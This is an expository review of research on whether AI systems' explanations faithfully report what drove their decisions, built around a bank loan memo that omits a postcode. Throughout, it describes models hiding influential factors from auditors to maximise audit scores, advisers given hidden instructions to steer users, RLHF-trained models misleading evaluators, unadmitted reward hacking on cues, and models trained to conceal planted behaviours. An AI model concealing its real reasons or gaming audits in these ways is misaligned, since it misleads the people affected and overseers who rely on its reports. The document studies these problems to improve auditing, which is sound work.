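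A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive reason raised it by another 0.32. A wrong verdict alone lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive reason lowered it by another 0.72. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably less misled.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison was not part of the registered plan, and the difference may simply arise because people who already rate a true headline as true can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation confirms it.

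Participants found explanations less credible when the reasons did not logically support the verdict. A reader can judge this from the text alone, but doing so would not expose the loan memo, whose reasoning is sound. In this experiment, "deceptive" refers to false claims about the world, not false accounts of how the AI reached its verdict.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations that argued for the AI's actual prediction. They asked 320 lay participants to judge whether students had passed a course or whether people earned above a certain income. All participants saw the AI's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation that GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

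The researchers expected that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Neutral explanations significantly increased reliance compared with showing the prediction alone, but reliance tapered off when the style was extremely persuasive. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Participants learned the right answer after every decision, which a distant decision maker seldom does.

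People may not notice even a large effect on their choices. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, which multiplied participants' odds of preferring it by roughly five to eight. For purchases, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two kinds of biased adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one. A superior who asked staff whether an AI tool was helpful would learn little about whether it was steering them.

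SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes widely quoted experiments in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it explained itself fluently and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. In the revised analysis, published in August 2026, differences in catching errors across the four types of support fell just short of statistical significance, so the contrast is weaker than it first appeared.

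### Readers who can check the reasons

Regulators and judges usually know more about their field than the participants in these experiments, and expertise can help people judge explanations. A study in *Nature Medicine* tested laypeople and primary care doctors with an AI system for diagnosing skin disease. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, laypeople trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Incorrect AI assistance did not mislead the doctors in the same way, and they did best when shown only the AI's prediction. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* adds that persuasive explanations have much less effect on people with clinical training, but still have some.

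In another medical experiment, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared ways of explaining a model's diagnoses to physicians, including radiologists. According to MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, step-by-step explanations improved performance by 7.2% over output without an explanation, and also did better than a list of alternative diagnoses. The researchers think that seeing the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors.

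The two medical studies differ in their tasks and in the form of explanation, so they don't directly contradict each other. The explanations in radiology probably helped because a physician can compare each step with the case. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* makes the related point that people are more likely to engage with an explanation when checking it is easier than doing the task themselves. The head of credit can easily check the debts in the loan memo, but not what part they played in the refusal.

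Explanations can also take a reader's attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), researchers tracked the eye movements of specialists in hospital rosters as they received recommendations with or without explanations. When there was an explanation, the specialists shifted some of their attention to it from the roster, but they did not accept significantly more recommendations.

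HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which also covers the skin disease study, reports that people relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own assessment. A head of credit could therefore read the application and write down a provisional decision before opening the memo. This might catch a refusal that makes no financial sense, but it would not catch one that looks reasonable and depends on the postcode.

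### Evaluators with the power to reject

In the published experiment closest to a manager's position, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied people selecting projects for support. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* describes how 228 people screened 48 submissions to a global health competition, making 3,002 decisions. According to a seminar notice from UMass, 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from GPT-4, and others received the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale.

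Lane and colleagues found that people with AI assistance were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, especially when it recommended rejecting a submission. Adding written rationales to the recommendations increased compliance further but did not improve decisions. There were also signs that the rationales led people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

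Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the research, in which the researchers conclude that rationales suppress "productive overrides", cases in which a person rightly rejects the AI's advice. They measured mistakes against the decisions of an independent expert panel and found that people with rationales wrongly rejected substantially more submissions. They attribute this to people reading the rationale instead of checking the submission.

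An earlier account of the experiment, Lane's *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), gives a more mixed picture. The rationales made no significant difference on objective criteria, but on subjective ones they made people follow the AI 12 percentage points more often. Mouse-tracking data also suggested that people who engaged more deeply with the AI's reasons for failing a submission on objective criteria overrode the AI more often, particularly when it had given a rationale. The two accounts may be compatible, since a rationale may help people disagree when they can check it, and they can check little in one about a matter of taste. The earlier account also found similar effects for experts and non-experts, so experience alone may not protect a manager.

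A superior may also receive a human expert's report without knowing how much an AI system shaped it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

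Both options were reasonable, so the participants weren't making mistakes. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If the head of credit rewrote the loan memo in their own words, a regulator might receive a sincere human account with the same omission and no sign that a model had supplied the reasons.

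### Court rulings and appeals

The available evidence on courts is more about people who receive rulings than judges who read explanations. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a case that a court had decided with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and others received no explanation.

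On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it reached its recommendation. Explanations seem to have increased trust mainly by making people feel respected.

The participants had only imagined a ruling, so they had no case file or earlier decisions to check the explanation against. If the explanation was sound, fewer appeals would save everyone time. But an unfaithful explanation could also reduce appeals, and without an appeal, a higher court has no chance to find the error. *AI and justice* (2026), a review by the British research charity the Nuffield Foundation, found no study of how individuals were affected when AI helped to decide their cases in the UK justice system.

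## Audit rules that make truthful reporting pay

A regulator that can rerun the bank's model can test the memo without waiting for an applicant to appeal, by changing one detail of the file at a time, as the credit officer did. But the model's answers vary from run to run, so each check takes several runs, and a regulator with thousands of files can check only a few details in each. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that how the auditor chooses those details can make honest reporting either the best strategy or a losing one.

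### The verification game

Zhang and colleagues treat the audit as a game. The auditor first announces how it will choose and score its checks. The model then makes a decision and reports a number from 0 to 1 for each factor, which should equal the factor's influence on the decision. To check a factor, the auditor replaces it in *n* trials and counts how often the decision changes. Two changes in three trials give a measured influence of 0.67. Each checked factor then earns:

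score = −(reported influence − measured influence)²

Unchecked factors earn nothing, so the best possible total is 0. Forecasters have long graded predictions of rain with the same squared gap.

Suppose the auditor picks factors by lot, without regard to what the report says. This is a *report-independent audit*. Let *r* be the reported influence of a factor, *d* its true influence and *m* its measured influence. The proof that honesty is best takes two lines:

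1. Since *m* equals *d* on average, the average of *(r − m)²* is *(r − d)² + d(1 − d)/n*.
2. The last term is measurement noise and doesn't depend on *r*, so the average loss is smallest when *r = d*.

The same holds for every factor, so the honest report has the highest expected total as long as each factor has some chance of being checked. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

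### Why checking the important factors rewards silence

An auditor with little time may prefer to check whatever the model calls important. Under the *proportional* rule that Zhang and colleagues study, an auditor with *k* checks gives each factor this expected number:

*k* × reported influence of the factor / sum of all reported influences

A report that gives every factor zero gets no checks at all.

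If a decision has two factors, each with an influence of 0.5, and an auditor can make only one check consisting of three trials, even an honest report loses points, because three trials can show an influence of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, but not 0.5. The average loss is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or 0.083. The table gives the expected scores (author's calculation from Zhang and colleagues' formulas).

| Report | Proportional checks | Checks chosen by lot |
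|---|---|---|
| Truth: 0.5 for both factors | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| Silence: 0 for both factors | 0 | −0.333 |

Staying silent scores best under proportional checks because it avoids the loss from noise. When the auditor chooses by lot, staying silent loses 0.25 for being wrong and 0.083 for noise.

This example depends on the auditor skipping its check when a report claims nothing. If the auditor checked anyway, an empty report would score −0.333 under either rule. But a report can also disclose one factor and omit another, as the loan memo does. Suppose that replacing the applicant's debts always reverses the refusal, while replacing the postcode reverses it 60% of the time. An honest memo reports 1 and 0.6. The auditor then checks the postcode with a probability of 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. When it does, noise in the trials lowers the score by 0.08 on average, so the memo's expected score is −0.03.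 If the memo cites only the debts, the auditor always checks the debts and the trials match the report exactly. That memo scores a perfect 0, so the bank would lose points by mentioning the postcode. (This is also the author's own calculation.)

Zhang and colleagues considered giving the model a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks. This reduces the incentive to omit factors, but it also creates an incentive to report factors that had no influence.

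### A share of checks fixed in advance

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose reserving a share of the checks, *s*, and spreading it evenly over all the factors. The auditor can still direct the rest towards the factors reported as important. Every factor then gets some scrutiny, and the total number of checks stays the same.

In the example with two factors, the truth still scores −0.083 whatever the share, while silence now scores −0.333 × *s*. Truth is therefore better than silence only if *s* exceeds 25%. If both influences are one third, the noise costs 0.074 and silence scores −0.185 × *s*, so the share must exceed 40%. When all factors have the same influence, the general condition is:

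*s > (1 − d) / (1 − d + nd)*

Weak factors are the hardest case. With an influence of 0.1 and three trials per check, the share would have to exceed 75%. More trials help because they reduce the noise that causes honest reports to be penalized. With ten trials per check and an influence of 0.5, a share of just over 9% is enough.

Zhang and colleagues report that a fixed share of 10% was enough to make truthful reporting do better than leaving an influence out on almost all of their data. That result depends on the data. They set the models to choose the most likely token every time, so a model would usually respond to the same edit in the same way. In one of their four sets of questions, the only edit was to delete a fact, and repeating a deletion adds little information. Influences measured this way tend to be close to 0 or 1, where there is hardly any noise and almost nothing to gain from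 leaving an influence out. The loan model gives different answers on different runs, and the postcode has an influence of 0.6, so the fixed share would have to exceed about 14% for the honest memo to do better than the one that cites only the debts.

Their theorem also compares the truth only with complete silence, as they point out, and smaller distortions can remain. With a fixed share of 25%, slightly understating the postcode's influence would shift some checks to the debts, so the loan model's best report would put that influence at about 0.57 instead of 0.6, an error a regulator could tolerate.

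The auditor could also offset the noise by adding *m(1 − m)/(n − 1)* to the score after each check. By the same algebra, this correction equals the noise term on average, so being checked would not lower an honest report's expected score. With three trials, the correction is 0.111 when the results are mixed and zero when they all agree. Any fixed share above zero would then make the exact truth the single best report, since every other report would have a negative expected score.

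### An ideal agent and five real models

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and DeepSeek. They gave the models 200 problems from each of four question sets, on arithmetic, social stereotypes, reading and common sense, and measured the influence of each factor with three trials. A program, the ideal agent, then searched for the report with the highest expected score under each audit rule.

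Under proportional checks, the ideal agent reported 63.1% of factors truthfully and falsely reported the other 36.9% as zero. With the bonus, it inflated 63.1% of factors. The matching figures suggest that the truthful 63.1% were the factors with no influence, for which zero is the right answer, and that the agent hid nearly every factor that mattered. When the checks were independent of the report, all its reports were truthful. With a fixed share of 10%, about 98% were. Two other proper scoring rules gave similar results, so the problem is how the auditor chooses its checks, not the squared gap.

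The size of the problem depended on how the auditor divided a case into factors. Merging the five factors in the stereotype questions into two broad groups raised the share that the ideal agent suppressed under proportional checks from 43.4% to 80.1%. The 10% share still restored truthful reporting in every version.

The real models chose from options that included the truthful report, complete silence and inflated claims. When shown each option's expected reward, they nearly always chose silence under proportional checks and the truthful report under report-independent ones. But they had been told to pick the option with the highest reward, so this mainly confirms that they can identify the largest number shown. When they were given only a description of the audit rule and had to work out the rewards themselves, they chose the truthful report much less often under report-independent checks.

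In a further experiment, the models played repeated rounds and saw their running score. They suppressed more factors under proportional checks, and the effect was clearest in the two strongest models over 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues treat this only as evidence of the effect's direction. Today's models may not exploit a badly designed audit unprompted, but a bank that chooses and instructs its model could exploit one deliberately.

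### What peer grading adds

Teachers face a similar problem when students grade one another's work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compared two ways of getting careful grades. The first rewards students whose grades agree with their classmates', and occasionally compares their grades with a teaching assistant's. The second ignores classmates' grades, compares a student's grade with the assistant's at a fixed probability, and otherwise gives the student a constant reward. The second scheme gave stronger incentives and needed fewer grades from the assistant. Under the first, students who want only to agree can all base their grades on something easy to see, such as an essay's length.

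A second model's agreement with the loan memo wouldn't show an auditor that the memo gives the real reason for the refusal. Both models might cite the applicant's debts because debts are the obvious reason to refuse a loan. The auditor can test the memo by rerunning the application with a new postcode and checking whether the decision changes.

But checks that depend on the report are not always harmful. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) describes a scheme that checks students more often when they report the less common of two grades. In one example with three students per assignment, it checks about 29% of those who report the rarer grade and 10% of the others. Honest effort is then each student's best strategy whatever the others do, and the teaching assistant has to grade only 18% of assignments, compared with 50% under a single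 fixed checking rate.

The difference is that students in Zarkoob and colleagues' scheme earn a reward only if the assistant checks them and agrees, so they have no reason to avoid checks, whereas a check in Zhang and colleagues' game can only lead to lost points. An auditor can safely concentrate on suspicious reports if doing so doesn't penalize honest reporters.

### Refusing reports that claim nothing

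Another way to discourage silence is to reject unexplained proposals. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, simulated a trader who proposes deals to a risk manager, both played by GPT-4.1. The trader could attach up to four claims that the manager could verify, for example that a deal's risk was within the limit. The manager rejected proposals that were close to the limit and came without such claims.

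All the borderline deals complied with the rules, but the manager approved at most 9% of them without claims and more than 96% with claims. With claims, under 1.3% of all approved deals broke the rules. Checking one randomly chosen claim in 30% of cases worked about as well as checking all four.

Requiring the trader to make specific claims made a clear difference in Bańka and Chudziak's results. The results give little support to their view that the threat of a random check keeps the trader honest. In the basic version of the game, approvals were just as high, and bad approvals just as rare, when the manager never checked anything. When the manager checked a single claim, no check failed.

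A regulator could adopt that requirement by rejecting any memo that doesn't state how much each factor on a standard list, including the postcode, influenced the decision. The loan memo would then have to give a figure for the postcode, and if that figure were zero, a few reruns could prove it wrong.

### What single-factor checks miss

A model can earn a perfect score in Zhang and colleagues' game and still misinform its reader. If the debts and the postcode are each enough for a refusal, replacing only one of them doesn't change the decision, so the game rewards a report that neither factor mattered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss such interactions. Testing every combination of ten factors would take 1,023 checks instead of ten. But ten factors form only 45 pairs, so an auditor could use some of the checks to test randomly chosen pairs.

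A fixed share of the checks also cannot cover a factor that nobody has listed. An automated search for hidden biases, like the one Arcuschin and colleagues built, could suggest factors to add to the list.

The result of a check also depends on what the auditor replaces a factor with. In one of Zhang and colleagues' questions, Helen does badly on the maths questions in an interview and John does well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at maths and rated the influence of gender as zero, but its answer changed when the researchers altered gender. They count this as suppression. But they altered gender by swapping the two people's identities. If the swap turned Helen into the one who did well, an unbiased reader would have changed the answer too.

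Rewarding honesty won't make a model's explanations accurate if the model can't identify what influenced its answers. When Zhang and colleagues had another DeepSeek model answer a question based on ten paragraphs, it named only one paragraph as important, but altering any of the ten changed its answer. They interpret this as mistaken introspection. Some of the changes may have been trivial, since the model had replied "Not provided in the text" and the researchers counted almost any difference in wording as a new answer.

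### Access to the model that made the decision

All of these audits require permission to rerun the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes how little access an outside investigator usually has. A developer can examine its model's parameters and training data, and a company that uses the model has its own logs and instructions. A regulator who arrives after an incident typically sees only inputs and outputs, unless the developer cooperates. Developers also update models without notice, and there is no standard way to prove which version produced a given answer. If the bank's supplier has changed the model since the refusal, the postcode test may give a result that is correct only for the new model.

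Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them through a programming interface or other means, including source code, as the European Commission's *Article 92* explains. Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). But this power concerns the underlying model and its developer, and the loan applicant's complaint is about a bank. The European Commission's *Article 77* is more relevant to that complaint. If documents aren't enough to establish whether someone has infringed fundamental rights, an authority that protects those rights can ask for technical tests of a high-risk system, which the market surveillance authority must organise within a reasonable time. A memo that doesn't mention the postcode could be a good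 ground for such a request, once the rules that classify credit assessment as high-risk apply in December 2027.

A company that recognises an audit can give the auditor different answers from those it gives customers, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showed. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that in an audit of 400 cases, split equally between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. They also cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found.

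Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the company which cases the auditor checks. The company first commits to answers for a much larger set, and the auditor then retrieves some of them with a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal which. To be confident of passing, the company has to falsify answers throughout the larger set, which makes it more likely to falsify one whose true answer the auditor already knows. In their experiments, the chance of catching the company often roughly doubled, but it stayed very small on a dataset where one group made up only 8% of cases, even when the auditor knew 50 answers. The calculations assume the company wants an 80% chance of passing. A company willing to take a bigger risk could falsify fewer answers.

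For the loan model, the larger set could contain thousands of applications, each with several postcodes. Hiding the selection serves the same purpose as reserving a share of checks in Zhang and colleagues' game, because nobody can adjust a report to suit checks they can't predict.

### What internal evidence adds

An auditor with deeper access could look inside the model as well as rerun it. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested whether such evidence improves an audit report. An AI auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, read 60 passages from 11 legal and policy documents and reported on the issues they raised. The passage and instructions stayed the same while the accompanying evidence varied. Some evidence packages contained key sentences from the passage. Others contained internal evidence from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, that had processed the same passage, including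 readable labels for patterns of activity inside the model and the words it seemed likely to produce, judging from intermediate stages of its processing.

In one version, Yoo secretly supplied internal evidence from a different passage. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better in every column except the last.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
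|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports less useful and tied them less closely to the text. The combination was slightly more useful than the key sentences alone, but it also supplied about seven times as many items, which may explain the improvement. The misuse scores partly reflect Yoo's definition of misuse, which mainly concerned internal evidence, so misuse was unlikely in reports that had none.

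Mismatched evidence produced the most worrying result for a distant decision maker. In 39 of those 60 reports, the reviewers rated the conclusions as largely correct and the misuse of evidence as serious. The auditor could still read the passage, so it often reached sensible conclusions and then cited irrelevant findings in support. Only three of the 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. Reports contained about ten citations each whether the internal evidence belonged to the right passage or the wrong one, so counting citations wouldn't reveal the problem either. A regulator who received such a report would see a sound conclusion with technical support and have little reason to question it. Yoo proposes including mismatched evidence as a routine control, since an auditor that cites it as readily as matching evidence isn't judging its relevance.

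However, internal evidence was unlikely to help in Yoo's task, because what a policy requires depends on its text and has little to do with another model's internal activity. Such evidence is more relevant to whether a postcode influenced a loan decision, because that depends on how the model made the decision.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of investigations.

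The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI system to write many varied openings for texts, which the tested model then continued. Tools that worked on the model's internals helped with some of the models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but made little difference with those that had learned it from example conversations. Altering a model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools also produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use.

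These results come from behaviours that the researchers planted, mostly in versions of one 70-billion-parameter model, and better tools for examining a model's internals may produce different results. For now, the results suggest that a regulator who must choose should prioritise permission to run many varied queries over access to the model's parameters.

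## Training models to report what drove their decisions

An audit can show that a model's explanations are unfaithful, but it doesn't improve them. Several research groups have tried to train models to give faithful explanations. Ordinary training doesn't teach models to do this, and some of it may make their explanations less faithful.

### What a reward for approval encourages

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's opinions of its answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the language model to produce highly rated answers more often. An explanation that convinces the raters earns the same reward whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

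Suppose the bank trained its model on credit officers' ratings of the model's memos. The officers would probably approve of a memo that cited debts and object to one that cited the postcode. The model would learn to cite debts, even if nobody at the bank wanted to hide anything. It could still use the postcode to make its decisions, because the officers rate only the memos.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

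| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions; general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs; the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

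The models' accuracy barely improved. After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and the second wrote faulty programs that passed all the evaluators' tests.

These figures now look unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code used by Wen's team and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that gave the rewards was given none of the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues used full stories and a newer language model to rerun the version of the experiment based on chatbot users' preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

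Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still didn't rise at its expense. The original result therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that the 2024 experiment provides little evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect.

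In the flawed experiment, the model that gave the rewards hadn't seen the story, so its position resembled that of a distant decision maker. Supplying the full story made it possible to reward correct answers, but the full loan file wouldn't be enough to reward faithful memos, because the file doesn't show how the model being trained used it.

Rewarding correct answers instead of approval doesn't solve the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints without disclosing them correspondingly more often in their reasoning traces. More generally, rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good can make that reasoning less informative about how the model decides.

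### Training a model to admit a cue

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, accepted that models will learn unwanted shortcuts and tried to make them admit it. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and worked in four steps:

1. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with and without a cue towards a wrong answer, and found the cases where the cue changed its answer.
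2. The model almost never acknowledged the cue, so they had Claude Sonnet 4 edit its reasoning to do so.
3. They trained the model to imitate the edited reasoning, using two of their seven kinds of cue.
4. They trained it again with a deliberately faulty reward, which favoured the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. Admitting the cue had no effect on this reward.

For comparison, they put two other models through the last step, one unprepared and one first trained to ignore cues. The table covers the five kinds of cue they left out of the preparation. Its last two columns show the share of all answers in which the model followed a cue without admitting it, which is *(1 − rate of admission) × rate of influence*.

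| Preparation | Influence admitted, before the faulty reward | Influence admitted, after | Unadmitted influence, before | Unadmitted influence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Training to admit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |

All three models ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time. The model trained to admit cues became no more resistant to them, but it usually disclosed them. Its rate of admission more than doubled during training with a reward that did not depend on admissions. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already mentions cues learns the shortcut more easily by reasoning about it openly.

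The 94% doesn't show that the model could tell which cues had mattered. By then nearly all the cues mattered, so a model that reported every cue it saw would have scored even better. If a loan memo always mentioned the postcode, a reader would learn little from it about whether the postcode had affected the decision.

The gain carried over to new cues, but all the cues were hints towards an answer in the same kind of exam question. A postcode is part of the case itself, and the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on hints would disclose a postcode's influence.

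Training the model to ignore cues worked better until the faulty reward made the cues useful again. After that, this model was influenced by cues without admitting it more often than the other two. A bank that has trained its model to ignore postcodes should therefore repeat the postcode test after any further training.

### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that also discourages false confessions. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is added, it may answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Its explanation should mention the added word if it changed the answer, and leave it out otherwise. The model earns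 1 point when the explanation does this and 0 when it doesn't.

The researchers chose examples so that the addition changed the answer in half of them. A model that always mentioned the addition, or never did, would therefore average only half a point. The researchers trained some versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on added words and others on added opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A.

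The main score is the correlation between whether an addition changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. With balanced examples and equal rates of both kinds of error, a correlation of *c* means that the explanation is right in *(1 + c) / 2* of cases. The scores started near zero, equivalent to being right 50% of the time. After training, the correlation for added words was 0.536 for Llama (about 77%) and 0.404 for Qwen (about 70%). For opinions, it was 0.664 for Llama (about 83%) and 0.607 for Qwen (about 80%).

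Cheah and colleagues also tried training the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their decision. The models became much better at this question, but their explanations still tended to omit or deny the influence. A bank could therefore have a model that answers correctly when an auditor asks about the postcode, yet leaves the postcode out of its memos. (The paper gives identical scores for opinions under both kinds of training, 0.664 and 0.607, so one pair may be a copying error.)

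Models trained with the reward also did well on new sets of questions, with correlations of up to 0.691, but much worse on new kinds of influence. Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on added words, equivalent to being right 59% of the time. Training on opinions didn't help with added words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. On this evidence, a bank would have to train its model separately on postcodes, names, religion and every other factor it was worried about, and the training might do little for a factor that nobody had considered.

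The explanations also became shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the addition. Shorter explanations are less likely to include a false mention, but they may leave out context that a reader needs.

The scores are also hard to interpret because Cheah and colleagues determined which additions mattered before they trained the models, and never updated those records. Training can change a model's decisions as well as its explanations. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from decisions shifting towards the old records, but they didn't measure that shift. They also describe the final evaluation once as a comparison with the trained model's decisions and once as a comparison with the original model's. If they used the original model's decisions, a high score wouldn't show that the explanations were faithful to the trained model.

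### Whether the words or the decisions changed

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training models to be consistent and distinguishes two aims that a single reward can conflate. *Self-description* training changes what a model reports about itself to fit its behaviour, while *self-alignment* training changes its behaviour to fit the report.

Suppose changing the postcode reverses the bank's recommendation in 60 of 100 files, and the memos never mention it. The memos are right about the postcode only in the other 40 files. After training, they are right in 90. The model may have kept making the same decisions while learning to mention the postcode in 54 of the 60 files where it matters and in four where it doesn't. Or it may have stopped using the postcode in all but ten files, while the memos still never mention it.

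A developer who has kept the original model can find out which happened by comparing the old and new memos with the old and new decisions. The table shows the number of files in which the memos and decisions agree.

| Comparison | If the memos changed | If the decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| New memos with new decisions | 90 | 90 |
| New memos with old decisions | 90 | 40 |
| Old memos with new decisions | 40 | 90 |

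If training changed the decisions, the model hasn't learned to report its reasons, and it would probably omit the next hidden factor too. A regulator may still prefer that outcome, since the memos are now nearly always right about the postcode and far fewer applicants lose a loan because of where they live. An earlier proposal was to hold the bank to the reasons it states. This training would build those reasons into the model, so the bank wouldn't have to correct each recommendation by hand.

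The new model would not help the applicant whom the old one refused, and whose memo is still unfaithful. It might also use a stand-in for the postcode, such as the branch where the customer applied. A regulator should therefore require the bank to keep the old version, and should test related factors as well as the one that caused the complaint.

Pres and colleagues warn that a model can also become consistent in a useless way, such as by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. For example, a lending model could be consistent by refusing every applicant and citing "overall risk" each time. They recommend combining rewards for consistency with ordinary training for useful answers. They also cite a finding that consistency training can strengthen a model's tendency to flatter users.

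### Explaining a model that stays the same

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) froze one model and trained a copy of it to explain the frozen model's decisions, so the training could not change those decisions.

They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", ran each question again without the hint, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained the copy to predict both results, on roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers. For comparison, they trained a Llama model of similar size to make the same predictions about Qwen.

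| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Whole prediction correct |
|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama model | 58.1% |
| Qwen without this training | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. The trained copy's improvement must come from better explanations, because the decisions it explains stayed the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, because the copy did much better than Llama. But a copy of Qwen can probably work out what Qwen would answer without the hint, because it would give the same answer itself. That may be a simpler explanation for the result. The predictions would be equally useful to a regulator under either explanation.

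The arrangement would suit a bank, which could leave its lending model unchanged and train a separate explainer on the results of thousands of postcode tests. An auditor could then compare the explainer's predictions with new runs of the lending model. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases people must always check such explanations against more rigorous methods, including direct experiments. They also worry that models that understand themselves better might be better at deceiving people.

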